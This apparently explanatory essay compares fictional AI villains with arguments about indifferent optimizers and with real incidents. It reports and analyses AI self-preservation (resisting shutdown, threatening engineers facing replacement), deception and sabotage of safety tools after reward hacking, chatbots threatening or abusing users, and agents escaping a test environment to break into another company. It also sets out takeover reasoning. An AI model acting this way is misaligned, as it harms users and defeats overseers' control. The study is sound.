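*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) covers 13,058 decisions by fictional machines in 783 works, a much broader sample than a single film series. Its main aim was to test whether present-day AI makes better choices than the machines of science fiction. The researchers, roboticists at Google DeepMind and Princeton, had a language model list works in which a robot or AI behaves well or badly and recall the moments when the machine makes a decision. A model then labelled the bad decisions by why and how the machine acted.

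Seven reasons account for about two thirds of the total. The examples in the table are ones that the model supplied.

| Reason for the bad decision | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of directives | 14.8% | Radius leads the revolt in *R.U.R.* |
| Utilitarian calculation | 14.6% | A shopping program recommends whatever earns the most profit |
| Conflicting goals | 11.9% | A computer in *Knight Rider 2000* kills a man it could have disabled |
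| Questionable risk assessment | 11.3% | A building's control system traps an investigator in *The X-Files* |
| Wrong conclusion | 5.9% | A robot in Isaac Asimov's "Reason" invents a god |
| Self-preservation | 5.1% | Skynet tries to kill Sarah Connor in *Terminator Genisys* |
| Lacks common sense | 3.7% | A character in *Come Away* is reluctant to help with a tea set |

No other reason gets above 0.5%. Hatred, revenge and malice are not among the top twenty reasons, the last of which has 0.1%. The most common tags for how the machines behaved are "lacks empathy" (18.4%) and "deceptive" (12.0%), while "aggressive" has 1.3% and "violent" 1.2%.

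This seems to be strong evidence against the idea that fictional machines hate people, but it wouldn't show that they are indifferent optimizers. Much of what the model found is misguided care rather than malice or indifference. A machine that misreads an order may mean well, and one that sacrifices a few people to save many gives human welfare a good deal of weight. So does AUTO, the autopilot in *WALL-E*, which uses force to keep its passengers away from an Earth it wrongly believes is still uninhabitable. The model put AUTO's decisions under several of the leading reasons.

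Hatred may also be missing from the list partly because of how the reasons were labelled. The twenty listed reasons add up to only about 70%. If the percentages are shares of all the tags, the rest must be spread over at least a couple of hundred rarer tags. The model did not merge synonyms, so "lacks empathy" and "lack of empathy" have separate entries, as do "mission priority" and "mission prioritization". Hatred, spite, vengeance and resentment could each be too rare to make the list but still add up to a noticeable share.

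More seriously, the model sometimes put resentful machines under other headings. Radius rebels in *R.U.R.* because he wants to rule people, not because he misunderstood an order. The model classified his revolt under misinterpreted directives, even while acknowledging that he was not acting on a direct instruction. In a test question based on the play, a robot describes its "burning resentment" of the humans who made it. The model also put the Daleks of *Doctor Who* under "strategic advantage" and described them as acting by rational calculation and not simple malevolence, although these creatures in armoured shells were bred by their maker to despise all other life.

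The question about Skynet's nuclear strike also misstates the machine's motive. In it, Skynet concludes that humanity threatens the stability of the world and that it must act to preserve life on the planet. "I am not driven by malice," it declares. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge the error, since in the film Skynet sees people as a threat to itself. All three errors make the machine more reasonable, and if they are typical, the table understates hatred.

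These errors happened because the model worked from memory, not from the books or films. Sermanet and colleagues say that most questions stay close to the originals and that a test of ethical choices doesn't need exact accuracy. That is reasonable for their purpose, but counting the machines' motives requires identifying them correctly.

The choice of works also weakens the result. The full list of 824 sources includes 95 scientific books, and the shopping program in the table comes from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A textbook has no reason to show a profit-maximizing program hating its customers. Some of the moments are also minor. The tea set counts as a bad decision, and "lacks empathy" covers the scene in *WALL-E* where the robot EVE ignores her admirer. The 18.4% is therefore not the share of machines that kill people without caring.

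So the percentages deserve little trust, although the count does suggest that machines in fiction do harm for many reasons besides hatred. (Sermanet and colleagues also use it to argue that the paperclip story is unlikely.)

### A survey by hand

Christopher Noessel, who writes a blog about interfaces in science fiction, had already done something similar by hand. Noessel (2018), *What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?*, lists about 115 films and television shows. He classified whole stories rather than individual machines, so the *Avengers* film about the murderous robot Ultron counts once even though it also has helpful AIs. For each story, he asked what an audience might reasonably conclude about AI in the real world, and he allowed more than one answer.

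*Untold AI* (Noessel, 2018) ranks 35 of these lessons by how often they occur. The most common is that AI will be a useful servant. "AI will seek to subjugate us" is third, "AI will seek liberation" sixth and "AI will be evil" seventh. Indifference ranks lower. "Humans will be immaterial to AI" is fifteenth, just behind the wish to eliminate humans, and the "unreasonable optimizer", which pursues its goal in ways most people would find unreasonable, is twenty-third.

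Evil is much more prominent here than in the language model's list, but the two lists don't measure the same thing. "Evil" describes a character rather than a motive, and a machine can subjugate people for what it thinks is their own good, as the defence computer does in *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Noessel calls his method more a craft than a science. His written list gives ranks without the number of stories behind them, so the difference between neighbouring ranks may mean little, and five of his films are *Terminator* films, a series he admits is overweighted. Still, he worked from stories he could look up, and he found both kinds of machine, with the wicked kind ranked higher.

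Noessel also argues that wicked AIs are common because an AI, like a space alien, is an "easy" villain. A writer can make it purely evil without condemning any country or ideology. He thinks film-makers relied on this most heavily between 1965 and 1985 and have largely given it up, since audiences now expect an evil machine to have a reason. He makes an exception for the *Terminator* series. But the Skynet of the first two films fits better under the lesson in sixteenth place on his own list, which is about AIs that violently defend themselves against real or imagined threats.

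## How a machine without hatred could destroy people

Skynet kills people because they might switch it off, while the machine in Yudkowsky's atoms line kills them because it has a use for their atoms. One argument covers both machines, and hatred plays no part in it:

1. A capable machine can have almost any goal.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with more matter, more energy and more security.
3. People use matter and energy, and they may threaten the machine's security.
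4. A machine that gives people no weight therefore has a reason to displace them.

A machine with a reason to displace people would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. It might lose more than it gained by acting, or it might lack the power to act.

### From a mailing list to a paperclip factory

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the core of this argument in a very short email in March 1999. Members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for future-technology enthusiasts, were debating how a machine that had rapidly made itself superhuman would treat people. Yudkowsky called the outcome a coin toss. Billy Brown was more optimistic in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). He expected such a machine to move on quickly to technology more exotic than anything made of atoms, and couldn't see it worrying about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms".

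Bostrom (1999), in a reply under the same title, objected that if the machine would be better off with our atoms, "however slightly", everyone could die unless its makers had taken care to make it ethical. Brown answered two days later that moving matter in bulk would seem agonizingly slow to a mind running a trillion times faster than ours, so it would probably leave for somewhere better suited to its projects, such as the surface of a neutron star. It might, but it could still send equipment back to take the Earth apart. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a slight gain would justify this, as long as the machine gained more than it used up in the process.

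The paperclip example came four years later, in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom first imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, well-meaning programmers produce such a machine through a mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom doesn't say what happens to the people. The machine's goal doesn't involve them, and readers must infer that nobody could live on a planet made of factories.

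Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk, drafted in 2006, also explains how a machine might get that much power. The line about atoms ends a passage on molecular nanotechnology, machinery that could rebuild matter from the molecules up. A machine that controlled it could rearrange the solar system without needing robot armies or blackmail. Yudkowsky thought this would kill us unless the machine chose its plans partly for their effects on living things.

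### Why a chess robot would resist being unplugged

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to show that a sensible goal would be about as dangerous as a silly one like making paperclips. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk from the year before, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more games, so it will treat a shutdown as one of the worst possible outcomes and try to prevent it. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

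Omohundro calls these tendencies drives. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from his website, explains that a machine will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom disliked the word in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

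Bostrom gave the argument's two main premises their usual names. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a few intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include survival, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

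A machine with a small goal may still use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine has no reason to stop if checking doesn't set back its goal and no other action would serve that goal better.

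It is less obvious how people could threaten a machine that outclasses them. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has pointed out that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which might beat the first even though people never could.

Orthogonality concerns only what is possible, so a machine could give people no weight or adore them. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares try to show which is more likely. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they think trainers cannot put a wish to help people directly into an AI and can only reward outward behaviour, such as answers that people approve of. An AI with more power than it had in training might find that drugging people into expressing happiness serves its goal best. Or it might have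 picked up an odd preference as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, adds that a machine would be unlikely to keep people around for their usefulness, because almost any problem has a more efficient solution.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, finds them most convincing when they argue that people lose if someone builds a machine that can do anything any human has done, carries out long-term plans and doesn't specifically prefer that we live happily. The claim that training would produce such a machine is easier to dispute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who were also defending their own company's work on AI, object mainly that the book's claims can't be falsified. That objection has some force against predictions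 about a future machine's goals, but less against the claim that a machine with no interest in people would take their resources, since anyone can check that reasoning in a model.

### What would make the machine spare people

A machine can leave people alone or displace them. If it leaves them alone, it gets whatever it values in their welfare, which is its weight w on people multiplied by H, the welfare at stake. It also runs a risk, which is the chance p that they interfere multiplied by the loss L if they do. If it displaces them, it gains G, the value of their resources to its goal after it has paid the cost of taking them. (This G is narrower than the one in the earlier score, which covered everything an action did for the machine's goal.) It spares people only if wH − pL is greater than G, or in other words if

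wH > G + pL

Suppose H is 8 billion, one unit for each person alive, and every other quantity is measured in units of the machine's own goal. The figures below are invented, and they give the same right-hand side for a paperclip maker and for Skynet.

| Machine | Gain G | Chance p | Loss L | G + pL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker | 790 million | 0.1% | 10 billion | 800 million |
| Skynet | 0 | 80% | 1 billion | 800 million |

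Both machines break even at a weight w of 0.1, because a tenth of 8 billion is 800 million. If w is 0.2, people's lives are worth 1.6 billion to the machine and it spares them. If w is 0.01, it would rather people lived, but their lives are worth only 80 million to it, so it kills them anyway. If w is zero, their lives count for nothing, and if w is −0.01, their deaths add to the machine's gain.

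The paperclip maker and Skynet differ only in where the 800 million comes from. For the paperclip maker it is nearly all G, and for Skynet it is all pL. Characters in a story would notice the difference when they tried to surrender. If everyone gave up every means of interfering, p would fall to zero. The paperclip maker would still gain 790 million from their resources and would kill them at any weight up to almost 0.1. Skynet would have nothing left to gain, so even a weight of 0.01 would save them. With w at exactly zero, Skynet would have no reason to prefer either killing or sparing them. A malicious Skynet would still kill them, and with w at −0.01 it would give up as many as 80 million units to do so.

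In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a related result. They divide a universe into regions. The machine scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores, and it can use resources from one region in another. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there. Suppose the machine can take resources from such a region without a permanent net loss, as with solar panels that eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. If those resources let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes something from the region. The result still holds when the machine cares a little about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to the score, which is the inequality without pL.

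One example is a universe made of bits. The machine's goal is to maximize the number of ones in certain regions. It can destroy any bit to gain one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to flip a bit. Suppose that people live in a region of ten bits that doesn't count toward this goal, and that a region that does count contains ten zeros. The machine destroys all ten of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn the zeros into ones. It would do this even if the people's bits spelled out something they treasured.

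Even if the machine values the people's region, it turns some of the bits there into ones and burns the rest, so people who liked the old pattern still lose it. A machine can therefore value a place, or some feature of it, without valuing the welfare of whoever lives there.

The theorem alone doesn't show that the machine would cause extinction, because "takes something" could mean taking one solar panel in an empty desert. Benson-Tilsen and Soares go on to argue that there is plenty to take. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on an average square metre holds around 100 million joules of chemical energy, or ten days' sunlight. They also acknowledge that their machine stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes its own destruction awkward to represent. The model therefore explains the paperclip maker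 much better than it explains Skynet.

### Domination as a human projection

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people fear an AI takeover because they wrongly associate intelligence with dominance. The two went together in our evolution as violent primates, but intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are clever and cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, so dominance seems to have more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Since AI systems did not evolve, they need not have a survival instinct either. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that stories of machine takeover project a human and rather male psychology onto intelligence.

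A machine could destroy people without hating them, which is a good objection to hateful fictional machines such as AM and Agent Smith. Yudkowsky argued much the same in 2001. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) repeated the argument under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", then warned that an AI might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes.

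The objection is much weaker against the chess robot, which has no survival instinct and no interest in status. It protects itself because it can't play chess when it is switched off. Chess programs already show a harmless form of this behavior. Stockfish, one of the strongest, has no feelings about its pawns but defends them because losing pawns tends to lose games. Zador and LeCun themselves state one of the argument's premises when they write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

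They would have a stronger reply if they denied that AI systems will be optimizers with goals reaching far into the future. A program that answers one question and stops would gain little by preventing people from switching it off afterwards. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this possibility, saying that we could either avoid building powerful machines that try to maximize anything or give them goals that include the right concern for people.

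A machine normally protects its goals from change, but Omohundro's talk also describes an odd exception, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. A machine in a conflict might deliberately add a goal of punishing anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself. It would then meet the test for malice, though it had none to begin with. If it could show its enemies that it had added this goal, they might leave it alone.

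### Plenty of room elsewhere

Brown's suggestion that the machine would go away has remained popular. A reader commenting on Caplan's 2016 post quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very smart AIs to be interested mainly in each other. Schmidhuber observed that people are much smarter than ants but don't exterminate them, except for the few that invade their homes.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) responds to the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because it would have so much else to use. The claim came from "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture all its light. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so leaving a hole to let daylight reach us would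 reduce the machine's energy supply by that fraction. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it, and the same applies to the machine and our sunlight.

The greater supply of energy in space therefore wouldn't by itself protect the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain that the machine will take both unless collecting the Earth's resources uses up more than it yields. The grid computer could make do with a dam upriver because it needed only a fixed amount of electricity. An optimizer with no upper limit would use the dam and keep the city's supply as well.

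Yudkowsky admits that his answer assumes at least one machine that wants the whole Sun. He argues that if a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. A lazy machine might also build a hardworking one to serve it, because that would take the least effort. Neither reason proves that someone will build a machine that wants the whole Sun, but one would be enough to destroy people.

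People might also hope to support themselves by trading with such a machine. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, and Yudkowsky illustrates this with hot dogs. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 sausages and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes its own 30 sausages and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 sausages, Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

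The sums assume that both countries will continue to exist. They do not show that Sylvania's work is worth more to Freedonia than Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but many were sent to glue factories because their work no longer paid for their hay. In the inequality, anything people can produce for the machine reduces G, because the machine would lose that output by killing them. This protects people only while they are more efficient than the machine at turning sunlight into something it wants.

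### How little care would be enough

Paul Christiano accepts that a wholly indifferent machine might use people as material, but he doubts that a real machine would be wholly indifferent. He argues that people would happily devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of whatever weaker creatures existed, and that a powerful AI could save humanity with a far smaller share of its own. He also thinks an advanced civilization could guard against the danger people pose with much less than a trillionth of its resources. The gain from using people as material (G) and the expected loss from leaving them alive (pL) would then both be tiny, so even a tiny concern for people (w) could outweigh them.

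Yudkowsky's sunlight figure supports Christiano's argument. A machine that would give up a billionth of the Sun's output to keep humanity alive would leave the hole in the shell, because the hole loses less than half that much. Keeping people alive without the rest of nature would take even less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that industrial expansion would wipe people out if the AI had no motive to keep them alive, but estimates that keeping them alive would slow that expansion only slightly.

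In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare us. But he thinks getting it to care a little is the same problem as getting it to care completely. Similarly, someone has to write all of Windows 11 even if a computer runs it only a tiny fraction of the time and runs the old operating system DOS the rest.

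*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, explains why a little care might go wrong. Suppose an AI puts a billionth of its resources into "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might count nearly all living things equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Or it might keep humans but edit them to suit its other tastes, as a kind person with enough power might edit the parasites out of nature. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. In the inequality, such a machine would give positive weight to something that only resembles H.

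The comparison with Windows is persuasive if care has to be built from nothing, but less so if a machine can pick up some care from the people it learns from. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it can, because they suspect that adopting bits of other people's values is a human quirk with roots in tribal life. They may be right, but both their view and Christiano's optimism are guesses about machines that nobody had built when they wrote.

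Christiano's optimism is also limited. In the discussion *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, he puts the chance that a misaligned AI kills us at 50%, and attributes less than half of the danger to an AI killing people incidentally, without caring either way. AIs might care a little about people and still fail to coordinate. Redwood Research adds that AIs might have preferences about humans because humans were prominent in their training, and that some of these could involve killing people or changing them beyond recognition. It considers this unlikely to be a large factor.

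If sparing people takes as few resources as Christiano thinks, a machine would be truly indifferent to them only if it gave their survival a weight of exactly zero. Even a slight fondness would lead it to spare humanity, while a slight dislike would matter more to it than anything it could make from our atoms. A purely indifferent machine might then be almost as unlikely as AM.

### Understanding a wish without sharing it

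In the best-known version of the paperclip story, someone tells a machine to make paperclips and it converts the planet into them. Sermanet and colleagues, who surveyed the decisions of fictional machines, argue that this is implausible because a machine clever enough to do that would also be clever enough to understand that nobody wanted it.

The machine surely would understand its makers' intentions, but the objection holds only if it would also act on that understanding. Bostrom had separated the two in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he cites the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. A machine might know exactly what its makers meant while caring only about the number of paperclips. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a very intelligent machine might never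 acquire them, or might have other desires strong enough to override them.

Bostrom's 2003 paper avoids the difficulty because it has the programmers making a mistake when they design the machine's goals, rather than the machine misunderstanding an order. The machine then pursues the goals it has. If it later works out that the programmers meant something else, that knowledge does not by itself change its goals.

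The objection still has some value, because a machine that understands what people mean could be easier to make safe. Its makers would no longer have to write down every human value themselves. They would still have to make the machine want to do what they mean, since understanding alone would not make it kind. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this should be possible in principle, but they see no realistic hope of doing it with present training methods.

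### From an unkind machine to a catastrophe

Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky that a paperclip maximizer would have a use for our atoms, and that AIs are not automatically nice. He disagreed about how quickly a machine could become powerful enough for this to matter, and thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a long debate with Yudkowsky on that question. Caplan also thought "not automatically nice" was a weak reason to worry, since it describes every species and every group of people. He found dangerous AIs plausible because governments would build them on purpose, but this scared him no more than the nasty governments that already exist.

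Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximizer smarter than us would be harmless, that machines would never get much smarter than us, or that nobody would build such a maximizer unintentionally. Another reader, John, thought Caplan had already abandoned the last position. If so many goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour, people could build a dangerous machine by accident.

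Caplan's doubts about speed are the more serious part of his case. Under the inequality, a weak machine may have good reason not to attack people. It would have to fight a war that it might lose, so it could expect to lose more than it gained by taking people's resources, which would make G negative. Even a machine with no concern for people would then do better to trade with them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, but only while the machine is not much more powerful than the whole human race. Bostrom argued in 2012 that a machine that cooperates because it benefits from doing so would change its behaviour at once if it expected to calculate more decimals of pi by destroying the human species.

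As for how long the weak period will last, Caplan wrote in 2016 that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive, ten years later. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities well before then. This suggests that Caplan expected progress to be slower than it was, but it doesn't settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who expected a machine with fully human abilities to transform or end the world within about two years.

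### Ted Chiang and the corporation

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang was more interested in why people find the optimizer believable than in whether it could exist. His 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News begins with Elon Musk's variation on the paperclip story, in which an AI told to pick strawberries covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, but technologists take it seriously because their own companies already behave this way, pursuing growth single-mindedly and without concern for whoever is in the way. He concluded that when Silicon Valley imagines a superintelligence, it is imagining capitalism without restraints.

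This reading of the story is about as convincing as the reading of *R.U.R.* as a play about workers. It explains why the machine has a production target and why nobody in the story can persuade it that it has made enough. It also gives writers a villain familiar to audiences, since many people have lost a job or a home to an organisation in which nobody wished them harm.

A fear of machines can come from someone's experience of business and still be correct, and corporations are, if anything, evidence that large-scale harm doesn't require hatred. The comparison fails when it comes to extinction. A company consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and it needs workers and customers. A tobacco company can profit while many of its customers die, but it would go out of business if they all did. Caplan's nasty governments similarly need taxpayers and soldiers.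 A machine that ran its own mines, factories and power stations would not need any of these people.

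## What real AI systems have added to the contrast

Ellison and Bostrom imagined AM and the paperclip maker before modern language models existed. Since 2023, language models have threatened users, told a student to die and broken into other companies' computers. The threats resemble AM's speeches, while the break-ins look more like the work of an optimizer.

### Where a resentful voice comes from

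A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of human writing. To predict what a character will say, it has to learn how that kind of character talks, and machines that hate people are stock characters. The collection includes science fiction, film scripts and arguments about Skynet, along with a great deal of human anger unrelated to machines. A company then trains the model further to answer as a helpful assistant. This makes the assistant persona, a character with a recognisable manner and attitudes, far more likely than the others, but the model can still produce them.

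A conversation can bring one of them back. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1:99 that the speaker is a resentful machine rather than the assistant. A user asks about its secret desires, a question 20 times as common in stories about resentful machines as in ordinary chats with assistants. The odds rise to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. The model may now produce a bitter sentence, which becomes part of the text it has to continue. If that sentence is 50 times as likely to come from the resentful machine as from the assistant, the odds rise to 1,000:99, or about 91%, and more bitterness will probably follow.

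These figures are invented, and a real model keeps no explicit tally of characters. The example still shows how resentment can take over a conversation even though no programmer put it there. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that such an emotion would not appear in source code by accident. But a language model can learn the words for it from people, who inherited the emotion.

### Bing and Gemini

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a first group of testers. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours and brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds hidden desires. The chatbot, which also went by the name Sydney, wrote that it was tired of its rules and of the team controlling it, and that it wanted to be free and alive. Later it told Roose that it loved him and insisted that he didn't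 love his wife.

Roose had asked the chatbot for its dark wishes, but Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got a threat by asking what it thought of him. The chatbot found on the web that he had published its confidential instructions on Twitter, and it wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him. The reply reads like resentment because it involves a wrong and a person to blame for it.

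Microsoft explained that very long conversations could confuse the model and that it tended to reflect the tone of the questions. The company soon limited conversations to five turns, which left fewer turns for bitter remarks to build on one another.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. "You are a blight on the landscape," it wrote. "You are a stain on the universe." Reddy was using Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults, and the tone of his questions doesn't explain the reply. Google called the reply nonsensical and said it broke the company's rules.

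The reply was in fluent English, and it sounds a lot like the leaflet in *R.U.R.* that calls man "the blight of the universe". The model was not necessarily echoing Čapek, since people have written this kind of abuse about each other for centuries. The reply mentions no grievance, so it reads as contempt rather than resentment. Gemini did nothing else to Reddy, so the episode gives no sign of a lasting wish to hurt him.

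### A villain learned from bad code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues produced a hostile persona in a model without training it on any hostile sentences. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what it thought about humans and AIs.

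A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, meaning ones that went against human interests or ordinary ethics, about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, about 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Only some of the misaligned answers were hateful, such as those saying that AIs should enslave humans. Others recommended fraud to a user who wanted quick money or gave dangerous advice to one who was bored.

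A control model trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers, so code alone was not responsible. Another control learned from the same flawed code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws to teach a security class, and it didn't turn hostile either. The apparent reason for writing the bad code therefore mattered more than the code itself. A plausible explanation is that someone who secretly gives a trusting customer dangerous code is probably a bad person, and the model trained on those examples generalised to the rest of that person's character.

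Owain Evans, who led the project, reported that the model talked about Skynet and AM when the researchers asked which fictional AIs it admired. The pair is odd because their motives are so different. The model seems to have picked up the popular idea of an evil AI, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

Researchers at OpenAI then looked for this character inside the model. They broke its internal activity down into separate features and compared these before and after the harmful training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that had responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening it made the model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour. This is much better evidence than a resemblance between the model's answers and a villain's lines, because changing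 the feature changed the answers. The researchers could also undo the damage by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples, even ones unrelated to ethics.

Later work found a less clear-cut pattern. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful training in several subjects produced misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. The training strengthened features for mockery, manipulation, role-play and requests to get round a model's restrictions. It weakened features for empathy, refusal, responding to a crisis and being an assistant. When the researchers sorted by hand the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, most had no obvious connection with good or bad behaviour. These results look more like an assistant dropping its role than one developing a hatred of people.

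*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that harmful training might damage the model's ability to keep characters apart rather than move the assistant towards a villain. The paper proposes testing this by repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to keep answering questionnaires differently for different characters. If the assistant still turned nasty, this damage could not be the whole explanation.

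A model can also go wrong without anyone choosing bad examples for it. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, without being trained to do any of these. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly did not misbehave in other ways. This matches Betley's result with the security class, where a harmless reason for the bad code also prevented the wider change.

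### Whether stories about evil machines make real ones worse

If models learn characters from text, fiction about hateful machines might partly explain how real ones behave. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes threatened engineers in tests where they were about to replace it. Euronews (2026) quoted the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind this view, suggests that the model took the test, a fictional office drama, for the opening of a story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. Most of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so it had learned little about how Claude should behave when it has tools and faces a dilemma. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved significantly worse when the AI in the scenario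 had a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so the name was only part of the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories in which AIs behave well, none of them about blackmail. The stories alone reduced misbehaviour. A larger set, which also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

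This is good evidence that fiction can improve a model, but weaker evidence that fiction corrupted it in the first place, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which it gave thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. This remedy used no robot stories and worked at least as well.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training small language models from scratch on different collections of text. They removed most discussion of AI from one collection, along with unflattering portrayals of intelligent non-humans such as Hal. They added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, to two others, with AIs behaving badly in one and well in the other. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.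 The researchers had written documents about situations similar to those in one group of scenarios but not the other, to see whether any effect would spread.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios with similar documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

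Ordinary writing about AI seems to make these models choose worse, since removing it lowered both figures. Adding more bad examples had only a small effect, which did not spread to the other scenarios. That effect disappeared after the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and the model with extra bad examples then did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples had a much larger and lasting effect.

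The study can't show that science fiction in particular was to blame. Tice and colleagues also removed news, research and warnings from AI safety writers, and the documents they invented ranged from film plots to textbook chapters. The bad choices involved things like avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, rather than acting out of hatred. A model could have learned them from Omohundro's chess robot as easily as from Skynet, so people who warn about indifferent machines may have contributed to the problem too.

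### Skynet Day and the other break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, reported that July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted its part, had become known as "Skynet Day". They added that the Skynet of the films was not imminent.

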